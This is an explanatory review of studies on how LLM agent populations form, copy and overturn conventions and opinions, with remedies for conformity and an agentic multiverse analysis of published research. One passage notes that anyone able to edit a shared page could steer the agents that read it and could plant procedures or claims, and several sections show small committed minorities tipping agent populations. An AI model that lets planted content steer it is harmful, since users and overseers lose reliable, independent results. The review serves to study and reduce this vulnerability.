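The wiki study can be used to estimate roughly how replacing the examples would change what an agent writes. In the wording rule that De Marzo and colleagues fitted, the two floors are the chance that an agent writes form A when every example uses B, and the chance that it writes form B when every example uses A. Suppose these floors are 0.05 and 0.04, which add up to the average for names coined on the wiki. The probability that the agent writes A is then 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 when every example uses A, and 0.05 when every example uses B.

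The next table repeats the calculation for the other types of convention, with each average split equally between the two floors.

| Type of convention | Use of A when all examples use A | Use of A when all examples use B |
|---|---|---|
| Coined names | 96% | 5% |
| Near-synonyms | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| Typographic habits | 86% | 14% |

The 96% agreement here comes almost entirely from copying the examples the agents are shown, so it lasts only as long as those examples do. The agreement that looks strongest is also the easiest to reverse, because agents have hardly any habit of their own to fall back on when a term is new.

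Anyone who can write on the page can steer the agents that read it, without access to the models or their prompts, and De Marzo and colleagues consider this the most serious part of their result. They expect new procedures and claims about the right answer to be as easy to plant as new names. Their data cover only wording, so this is untested, and an agent may check a claim more carefully than an abbreviation.

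In practice, new examples are often added without removing the old ones. If a page contains 20 uses of A and someone adds 20 uses of B, the chance that the next agent writes A falls only to about 50%. Deleting the old examples would have a much larger effect than adding new ones.

The calculation also fits newcomers best. When agents that had already used one form came to a page where the other was more common, they followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms, but only about half the time for coined names and typographic habits. This is the closest evidence in the wiki record of what happens when an agent's examples change, and it suggests that an agent's own earlier work weakens the influence of new examples. Gao and Xiao's agents were revising reports they had already written, so they may have been harder to influence than newcomers would be.

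### How agents settle on a convention

A convention is a shared choice among options that are equally good, such as which side of the road to drive on. Matching the others is the whole point. Researchers study how conventions form with the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 language-model agents play it as follows:

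1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses a name from the same ten letters, listed in random order, without knowing what the other will choose.
3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points.
4. Each agent's memory keeps both choices, the outcome and the points from its last five games.
5. The program picks another two agents, and the game continues.

The prompt doesn't mention a population, and agents earn nothing for wider agreement. Early games mostly fail because partners with empty memories choose different letters. But once one letter becomes a little more common than the others, it succeeds slightly more often. Agents tend to repeat what succeeded, so that letter spreads further.

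Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models each settled on a single letter. This took no more than 15 population-wide rounds for every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others. Given the whole alphabet, individual agents strongly preferred "A", so the population always settled on it. With the ten-letter list, which did not include "A", Flint Ashery and colleagues found no significant preference in the first choices of Claude or Llama 2 agents, but populations of these agents still favoured certain letters. The researchers call this a collective bias. Their test could have missed a small individual preference, so they also looked for the point at which the bias appears.

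For this, the researchers used games with only two names. In the example they analyse in detail, agents kept a name after a first success 99.4% of the time and dropped it after a first failure 97.3% of the time. Agents treated the two names alike until the third game. After two failures in which M and Q had come up in a certain order, agents chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same failures with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These rates would have been equal if agents had no preference between the names. The bias was therefore in how agents responded to their history, so a test of their first choices could not reveal it.

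### How a committed minority changes a convention

In the naming game, an agent's examples come from its partners, and researchers can change those examples by adding a committed minority, a small group that always uses the same name. Flint Ashery and colleagues waited until every agent's memory contained only the established name, then introduced agents that always used the other one. The minority converted the whole population if it was above a critical size; otherwise, the population stayed in a mixed state.

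The size of the committed minority matters so much because a larger one starts with far more recruits, who then become examples of the new name for others. By a rough calculation, if committed agents make up a quarter of the population and everyone else still uses the old name, about 10% of the ordinary agents at any moment will have met the new name in at least three of their last five games. If committed agents make up only a tenth, that figure falls to under 1%.

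In earlier theoretical models, the committed minority needed to overturn a convention was between 10% and 40% of the population, and in a controlled experiment with people it was about 25%. For language models, it varied widely with the model and the name. It took a larger minority to overturn a name that the population would probably have chosen anyway, while Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured name without any committed agents.

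### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game is well known, so the models' training data may include texts about it. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds to Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, who argued that the populations agreed because the models had learned that such games end in agreement. They had shown the game's prompt to a language model, which recognised a coordination game, advised repeating a choice after a success, and predicted rapid agreement. They also argued that keeping the last successful name makes agreement trivial.

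Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that recognising the game doesn't explain the results. When they asked several models whom they were playing, every answer described a single opponent. Always repeating the first success works for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. The training data also can't determine which of several equivalent letters wins. A model that only followed a memorised script would keep the established name when a committed minority appeared.

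The reply is convincing against the idea of a script, though a model's description of the game may not reflect what determines its choices. The reply doesn't rule out that models learned the habit of repeating a success from their training data. That would matter for whether agents invent conventions by themselves, but less for how easily conventions change, because agents responded to their new partners wherever the habit came from.

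### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how a population's size affects the convention it chooses. Running thousands of real agents would have been too expensive, so they simulated them. An agent with two names to choose from and a memory of five games can be in only 1,365 different memory states. For each state, they recorded the probability that a model would choose each name, and the simulated agents made their choices using these probabilities. Simulations of this kind closely matched games with real language-model agents.

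They tested four models on 11 pairs of words, many of them with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Individual GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "African" and "White". The next table shows how often populations of these agents settled on "African".

| Agents in the population | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Early luck largely decides the outcome in a group of three, but it averages out in a group of 1,000, where even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome every time. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama populations never settled.

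Population size can even reverse the result. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Someone who tested only one agent, or a group of three, would have predicted the wrong result for a larger population.

The song experiment seems to contradict this, because populations of 720 agents with the same model produced different winners. The difference may be that the song counts, which agents could see, included every early recommendation, while a naming-game agent's first game drops out of its memory after five more. Early luck therefore has less chance to affect later choices in the naming game.

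Flint and colleagues analysed what happens in an infinitely large population once everyone uses the same name. For most combinations of model and words, agreement on the favoured name was stable, so small disturbances died out. Agreement on the other name was only sometimes stable. Where it was unstable, a few deviating agents could start a complete reversal. Where agreement on either name was stable, the population would keep the name it had until a large enough disturbance moved it to the other.

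### Agreement that outlasts its source

Committed agents in these experiments stayed in the population. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, also tested what happens when they leave. Each of the 50 agents in a population held one of two opposing opinions. At every step, one agent saw a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and stated which of the two it supported. It had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion.

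The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and one formula described nearly all of the responses:

P(A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

- *m* is the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B, so it runs from −1 to 1.
- β measures how strongly agents follow the majority.
- *h* measures the model's own bias, with positive values favouring A.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

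The table compares this formula, for β = 2 and two illustrative biases, with the wiki rule for coined names.

| Agents that hold A now | Wiki rule: next agent picks A | Opinion rule, *h* = 0.1 | Opinion rule, *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 6% | 17% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 60% | 83% |
| 90% | 87% | 97% | 99% |

With the weak bias, an agent that sees 10% support for A picks A only 6% of the time, so a majority for B grows even though the agents lean slightly towards A. This is conformity in the biologists' sense, because agents follow the majority more often than they would by copying at random. With the strong bias, support for A rises from 10% to 17% and keeps rising, so the population returns to its preferred opinion.

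Under the wiki rule, populations do not get trapped in this way. If each generation of agents reads only what the previous one wrote, the use of A drifts towards the floor for A divided by the sum of both floors, whatever its starting level. For coined names, this is about 56%. The use of A covers half the distance in about seven generations for coined names and about two for typographic habits. Agreement therefore fades gradually when agents copy in proportion, but it can last when they exaggerate the majority.

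De Marzo and colleagues calculated how strong a bias must be to free a population from an opposing majority. For β above 1, the limit is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2, this gives 0.27, which lies between the two biases in the table. More than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B were below the limit, as were about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then started populations with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, and the limit correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that returned.

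Researchers added stubborn agents to Gemma populations and later removed them to test whether agreement lasts without the agents that produced it. In one test, the opinions were "gender self-identification", which Gemma populations adopted when they started evenly split, and "biological sex classification". Thirty-five stubborn agents moved the 50 ordinary agents to the second opinion, and the ordinary agents kept it after the stubborn ones were removed. In another test, 225 stubborn agents moved a population from renewable to non-renewable energy, but the population returned to renewable energy after they were removed.

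After the stubborn agents were removed, the agents they had converted served as examples for one another. By contrast, Gao and Xiao's five exemplars stayed fixed while the agents revised. Agreement on a method would be harder to undo if each round's reports became the exemplars for the next.

The formula also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to change the population's opinion. In a population of 50 with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, about six could move everyone from the disfavoured opinion to the favoured one, but the reverse would take about 15. Similarly, in the naming game, overturning a favoured name takes a larger minority. De Marzo and colleagues measured tipping points by gradually changing the number of stubborn agents, and the results closely matched their theory. In some cases, less than 10% of the population was enough.

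These agents were unusually easy to sway. They saw labels without arguments, had to answer with only a label, and couldn't consult their own earlier opinions. On the wiki, being able to consult an earlier opinion clearly made agents less likely to change their minds. An agent that had written a long report supporting its choice might also resist longer.

### Forecasting a tipping point from one agent

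Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, so they should be able to measure how one agent responds to its peers and calculate from that what a population will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, using agents that decide whether to share a political post. Each agent sees how many of the accounts it follows have already shared the post. If it declines, it decides again whenever that number rises.

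The researchers measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the chance that an agent shares a post when *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination, with *k* running from 1 to 155. An agent that has seen up to *m* accounts share the post has had *m* chances to join in, if the number rises by one each time:

chance of having shared = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

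If an agent's chances of being persuaded at its first three exposures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance that it is persuaded by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Repeated exposure can therefore persuade an agent that would probably decline at any single exposure.

Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict how far posts would spread in networks of 1,000 language-model agents. The predictions were close, including for the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to take off. In networks where a few accounts had very many connections, that fraction ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post.

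The forecasts worked only when the measurements took into account how many contacts each agent had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the same proportion, agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. In the networks with a few highly connected accounts, a forecast based on the average response to each proportion predicted that posts would spread widely from almost no initial sharers. A forecast based on the correct response predicted that between 4% and 13% of agents would have to share a post first.

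The content of the post also mattered, especially for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time if it was about gun rights, but no more than 23% of the time for any of the other three posts. This suggests that, with exemplars, an agent's response to four reports out of five may not predict its response to 40 out of 50, or to four out of five on another question.

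The study used one small model, Mistral 7B, and the agents had no memory, so a complete table of their responses was bound to predict their behaviour well. Agents also couldn't withdraw a post after sharing it, so this version of the method can forecast when a population will adopt something but not when it will give it up.

### An experiment with different exemplars

Researchers could test the role of exemplars directly by giving agents different sets of five reports. Market efficiency would be a suitable question, because in Gao and Xiao's experiment 71% of the agents that began with autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio.

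| Group | What agents read | Main comparison | What a difference would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated | The highest-rated reports, described as such | No exemplars | The full effect of the exemplars |
| Unrated | The same reports, with no mention of ratings | Top-rated | The effect of the rating |
| Random | Reports drawn at random, with no mention of ratings | Unrated | The effect of the reports' quality |
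| Mislabelled | Low-rated reports, described as top-rated | Top-rated | Whether quality matters when the label is the same |
| Opposite method | Reports that use autocorrelation, described as top-rated | No exemplars | Whether agents follow whichever method they are shown |

A fifth group should revise without examples, as a control. The first four groups should all see the same number of variance-ratio reports. Otherwise, the random group might switch less often just because fewer of its examples used that method.

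Agents that already use autocorrelation cannot switch to it after reading about it. The opposite-method group and its comparison group should therefore start with the variance ratio, as every Opus agent did.

How many agents would this take? Suppose that 71% switch in one group and 50% in another. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. With *p*₁ = 0.71, *p*₂ = 0.50 and their average *p̄* = 0.605, the number needed in each group is

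*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= (1.96 × 0.691 + 0.84 × 0.675)² ÷ 0.21² ≈ 84

Only agents that start with the relevant method count towards the 84. Since 87% of Sonnet agents began with autocorrelation, about 97 would have to write a first report to get 84 that start with it. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 71% versus 61%, would take about 350 agents in each group.

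The figure of 84 is also correct only if agents respond independently, which they won't if they all read the same five reports. One unusually persuasive report would affect the whole group, and adding more readers wouldn't reduce that effect. Giving each group many different sets of reports would be better. With seven readers per set and a correlation of 0.1 between their responses, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, to about 134. Twenty sets with seven readers each would provide 140.

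Researchers can cut costs with software agents, but not with people, by saving an agent's first report and having the agent revise it separately under each condition, as if it had never seen the others. At the average prices Gao and Xiao paid, a design with 140 agents per condition that reused first reports for the Sonnet groups would cost about $4,200, not counting reviews or a second comparison group for Opus. Their original experiment cost $1,558.

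One more round of revision would test whether replacing the examples changes which method agents use. After agents have read the top-rated reports and revised, half would receive the reports that use the opposite method, and half would keep the first set. Both groups would then revise again. If many more agents return to autocorrelation in the group with new reports than in the group that kept the first set, the new examples caused the change.

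## How can agents learn from good examples without losing independent judgement?

An agent that ignores its peers keeps its independence but learns nothing from them. A method for reducing copying should therefore be scored on both independence and learning. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) call these scores resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it gives up when its peers are right.

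They tested six remedies on 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then learned that its peers all agreed on a different answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how five of the remedies changed the two scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer (devil's advocate) | +1.5 | −3.7 |
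| Tell the model to think independently | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Ask it to switch only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Ask it to double-check its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Ask it to reason before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Every remedy except reasoning reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance. Whether such a remedy improves accuracy overall depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose the agent is right 75% of the time, and so are its peers, independently of the agent. The peers are then wrong when the agent is right on 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% of questions, and right when the agent is wrong on another 18.75%. Double-checking raises resistance by 7.9 points and lowers receptivity by 15.3, so it changes accuracy by 0.1875 × (7.9 − 15.3), a loss of about 1.4 percentage points. It would raise accuracy only if the peers were right less than about 61% of the time.

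Double-checking had looked better in earlier work. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), Llama3-70B kept 68.5% of its right answers with both misleading peers and distrusted ones when it double-checked, up from 28.6%. Qwen2-72B, however, gave up 45.0% of its right answers to peers it had learned to trust, up from 30.5%. Qu and colleagues found that a similar prompt mostly made models return to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

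Training seems to have a similar problem. Song and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, some with simulated peers in their prompts and some without. On one set of questions, a version trained with peers lost 4 to 9 points under peer pressure, while a version trained without them lost 10 to 14. But the version trained with peers also scored lower when it answered alone, so both averaged between 56% and 57% under pressure.

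### Record independent answers first

The simplest way to protect independent judgement is to isolate agents from one another and store their first answers before they see anything else, as Gao and Xiao did. Those answers survive any later copying and can still be counted in a vote. This requires a full analysis by every agent, which in their experiment cost about 10% more than a revision after reading exemplars.

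Storing an agent's answer before it sees its peers' answers keeps a record of its independent judgement, but may make the agent less likely to change that answer when it is wrong. Qu and colleagues had models reason step by step both before and after seeing their peers' answers. The models lost 36.5% of their right answers instead of 63.9% when all the peers were wrong, but they also corrected fewer of their own errors when all the peers were right. Qu and colleagues suggest that the models kept following their earlier reasoning, which stayed in the conversation, even when it supported a wrong answer.

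One way to avoid this would be to save the agent's first answer where the agent can't see it, then have a fresh run compare that answer with the exemplars. This approach appears to be untested.

### Show exemplars with different methods

If all five exemplars use the same method, an agent has no good example of any other. Reviewers could instead pick the best report for each method.

The closest test compares a divided group with a unanimous one. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, adding one peer with the right answer to a group that was otherwise wrong cut the share of right answers that models abandoned for the group's answer from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU, and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The dissenter's answer matters, because a dissenter with a different wrong answer barely helped and made 14 of the 23 models less resistant to the group on MMLU. Even a correct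 dissenter can increase conformity. Weng and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B gave up about 40% of its right answers when one of six peers was a correct dissenter, compared with 30% without one.

An exemplar chosen only because it is different could therefore do harm. Varied exemplars also don't guarantee independent judgement. Gao and Xiao's exemplars were split on trading volume, yet few agents kept their own measure.

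### Hide ratings and counts

An agent that sees no score has to judge a report by its content. The song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* is the most direct test of this, because it hid the recommendation counts in one simulated world per model and displayed them in the others. Showing the counts but shuffling the list was a milder remedy that also helped. Listing songs by popularity instead raised the average divergence from independent choices by 65% in 12 of the 13 models, so shuffling would remove about two fifths of that divergence.

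Rank labels carry even less information. Qu and colleagues gave some of the six peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 points when it was wrong.

Hiding accurate numbers deprives agents of useful information. Agents in the grid search game, for example, needed their neighbours' payoffs to know which cells were worth visiting. A sensible rule would be to show measured results and hide opinions. Hiding the ratings of exemplars is untested, and it would only partly remove the reviewers' influence, because reviewers have already chosen which reports the agents see according to their own taste.

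### Ask for a reason

Requiring a reason for switching should stop an agent from changing its answer just because others did. Hussain and Nielbo wrote their prompt for this purpose and told models to favour neither the majority nor their own first answer. The prompt still reduced receptivity by more than twice as much as it increased resistance. They point out that confident peers look the same from inside the exchange whether they are right or wrong, so an instruction can change how readily a model follows its peers but can't specify when it should.

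Stated reasons are also poor evidence of why a model gave an answer. Weng and colleagues questioned models about answers on which they had conformed. The replies acknowledged being influenced in 160 of 254 cases for Llama3-70B and 7 of 260 for Qwen2-72B. A written reason is still useful to a reviewer, who can dispute a claim such as "dollar volume tracks the flow of money."

### Check answers instead of counting them

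Qu and colleagues recommend that agents check a peer's answer against the task. Reasoning before answering is a weak form of this check, and it was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity. In MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed much in subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models' derivations were wrong too often to help, and reasoning, like the other remedies, raised one score but lowered the other.

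Hussain and Nielbo expect searches and software tools to work better than reasoning, because their results don't depend on the model's own derivation. They haven't tested this. Coding agents already have such tools, so an agent that reads an exemplar could rerun the exemplar's analysis on the data. That would reveal a coding mistake, but not whether "volume" means shares or dollars.

### Mix models

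Agents that run on different models start with different habits, so their agreement should be stronger evidence than agreement among agents on the same model. But mixing models didn't prevent imitation in Gao and Xiao's experiment, where most Sonnet agents adopted the Opus agents' measure of market efficiency.

Agents in mixed teams might also copy and correct each other less, if they discount peers from another group as the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* did. The song experiment used one model per population, so it did not test whether mixing models slows a cascade.

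Almost all of these results come from questions with a known answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* points out that conformity research generally has this limitation. For example, nobody can compute receptivity for a choice between two valid methods.

### Agentic multiverse analysis

Gao and Xiao concluded from the imitation they had seen that agents should judge methods without being shown rated results to copy. Their alternative takes a published study and maps how its conclusion depends on the choices behind it. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and the agentic version divides it among eight agent sessions:

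1. One agent writes down the study's main claim and published estimates, and a person checks the file. A second agent must then reproduce the estimates from the study's data.
2. A third lists every fork it can find and all the plausible options at each, including options it suspects are wrong. It found 138 to 266 options per study.
3. A fourth grades each option valid, questionable or invalid. It chooses the four to eight forks that matter most and combines their valid options into a grid, usually of 100 to 250 analyses. It also fixes the test of statistical significance. No estimate from the grid exists yet, so the agent can't favour options for the results they give.
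4. A fifth writes a program that runs the whole grid.
5. A sixth reviews the code and recomputes three results at random. A serious error sends the program back.
6. The last two look up what the study's authors wrote about the decisive forks and compile a report, in which a script must compute every number.

The code reviews found five serious errors and 41 major ones across ten studies. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers. Written reviews had not moved the original 150 agents in any common direction, but the code reviewers were checking whether the code matched its label, which is an easier question because it has a right answer.

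No agent in the framework learns a method from another's finished work, so the framework avoids the problem of learning from good examples more than it solves it. Agents that have to improve with experience would need something else.

### One study as an example

Gao and Xiao applied the framework to ten studies from a management journal and kept their identities secret. "Paper A" estimates how a policy introduced on a single date changed people's later behaviour, by comparing outcomes just before and just after that date. The grid contained 216 valid analyses. Two figures summarise it:

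sign consistency = (valid analyses with the published direction) ÷ (all valid analyses)

survival = (valid analyses with the published direction and p < 0.05) ÷ (all valid analyses)

All 216 estimates were positive, matching the published sign, so sign consistency is 100%. Some analyses gave identical estimates, leaving 191 distinct ones. Of these, 58 were also significant, so survival is 30%.

The definition of the outcome explains most of the gap. With the published definition, 58% of the distinct estimates were significant, compared with 2% under the alternative. The validating agent also rejected some of the study's control variables because they were measured after the policy took effect, and without them the typical estimate was half the published one. The direction of Paper A's result looks solid, but its size looks doubtful and its significance appears to depend on how the outcome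 is defined.

Survival depends on which analyses the agents put in the grid, so it isn't the probability that a study is right. Each analysis counts equally, even if it is nearly the same as another. If the agents had added a second alternative definition that also survived 2% of the time, with as many analyses as each of the other definitions, survival would have dropped from 30% to about 21%. A small study can also have low survival because it has too little data.

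### Ten studies and a second model

The ten grids produced 1,755 estimates. Each study cost between $28 and $96, with a median of $56, and took about three hours of agent time. Gao and Xiao then had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole procedure without seeing the first results, which came from Anthropic's models. Where the table gives two figures for a study, they are for its two outcomes or analyses.

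| Paper | Sign consistency | Survival | Survival, second model | Same overall verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% | No |
| B | 72% | 9% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% | Yes |
| D | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | 0% | No |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| F | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | 0% (second analysis only) | Yes |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% | Yes |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% | No |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% | No |
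| J | 93% | 47% | 0% | Yes |

The estimated effects mostly kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. Paper C, for example, studied a policy that applied to whole areas, but it calculated standard errors as if smaller units had received the policy separately. Correcting this changed the published result from p < 0.001 to p = 0.15, although the typical estimate was slightly larger than the published one.

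In Paper J, 90 of the 91 surviving analyses also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it, so survival alone doesn't show that an effect is real.

The published articles left out many of the decisive forks. Five of the ten contained an explicit claim about a choice that their own data didn't support. Readers would find this useful to know, but few research teams would have the resources to look for it by hand. The ten studies aren't a random sample, so the results don't show how fragile published research is in general.

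The judgement of validity is the weak point, since the two models gave the same grade to only 66% of matched options. Just 17 of the disagreements were between valid and invalid, and the rest involved the middle grade. But the comparison overstates agreement because it leaves out options that only one model had listed. The models agreed more often about statistical technique (74%) than about what to measure and on whom (60%), which is where the 150 agents had differed most over volume.

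Gao and Xiao judged that the two runs led to the same verdict on six of ten studies. Their standard for agreement is loose, however. They counted Paper J because both runs ultimately cast doubt on the effect, even though survival was 47% in one run and 0% in the other.

Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance test. For Paper H, one model chose a test that no analysis passed, while the other chose one that 38% passed. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, agreed with the second on Paper H but approved no test for Papers A and D. On Paper I, the second model never listed a correction for an existing trend that the first had applied throughout, which made the conclusion look much safer. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling the forks that several models propose, which is the best argument so far for mixing models. Pooling would fill gaps in the list, but someone would still have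 to decide which options are valid.

Gao and Xiao also haven't tested the framework against known answers, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how often it raises a false alarm. They propose trying it on findings known to be sound and on studies with deliberate flaws.

### Should agents agree at all?

Gao and Xiao reject the idea that AI analysts should settle on one best analysis. They think this would replace visible disagreement with "an invisible sensitivity to whichever option the models happen to share". They argue in their first paper that agents with the same training and instructions have few personal reasons to differ, so when they do, the question must be underspecified. If agents disagree over volume, for example, whoever asked the question learns that they need to say which kind of volume they meant.

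Weng and colleagues note that conformity can also help a group reach consensus, which a group needs when it has to act. Some variation is simply error, and the options that the validating agents rejected aren't worth keeping just for the sake of diversity.

The argument from shared training is also too strong. Agents can disagree because of chance or a bug, and they can agree on a vague question out of habit, as nearly all the Codex agents did when they counted shares. Disagreement is a reason to look for an ambiguity, but a question can be ambiguous even when agents agree on the answer.

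Even so, keeping the variation seems the better default for questions like these, at least until someone finds out where it comes from. They can then correct an error or ask the person who posed the question to clear up a real ambiguity. Exemplars remove variation from both sources without distinguishing them. If five top-rated reports had all measured trading in dollars, they might have led 150 agents to agree on growth of about 6% a year. A reader who wanted to know whether people were trading more shares would then have got the wrong answer, with no sign of disagreement among the agents.
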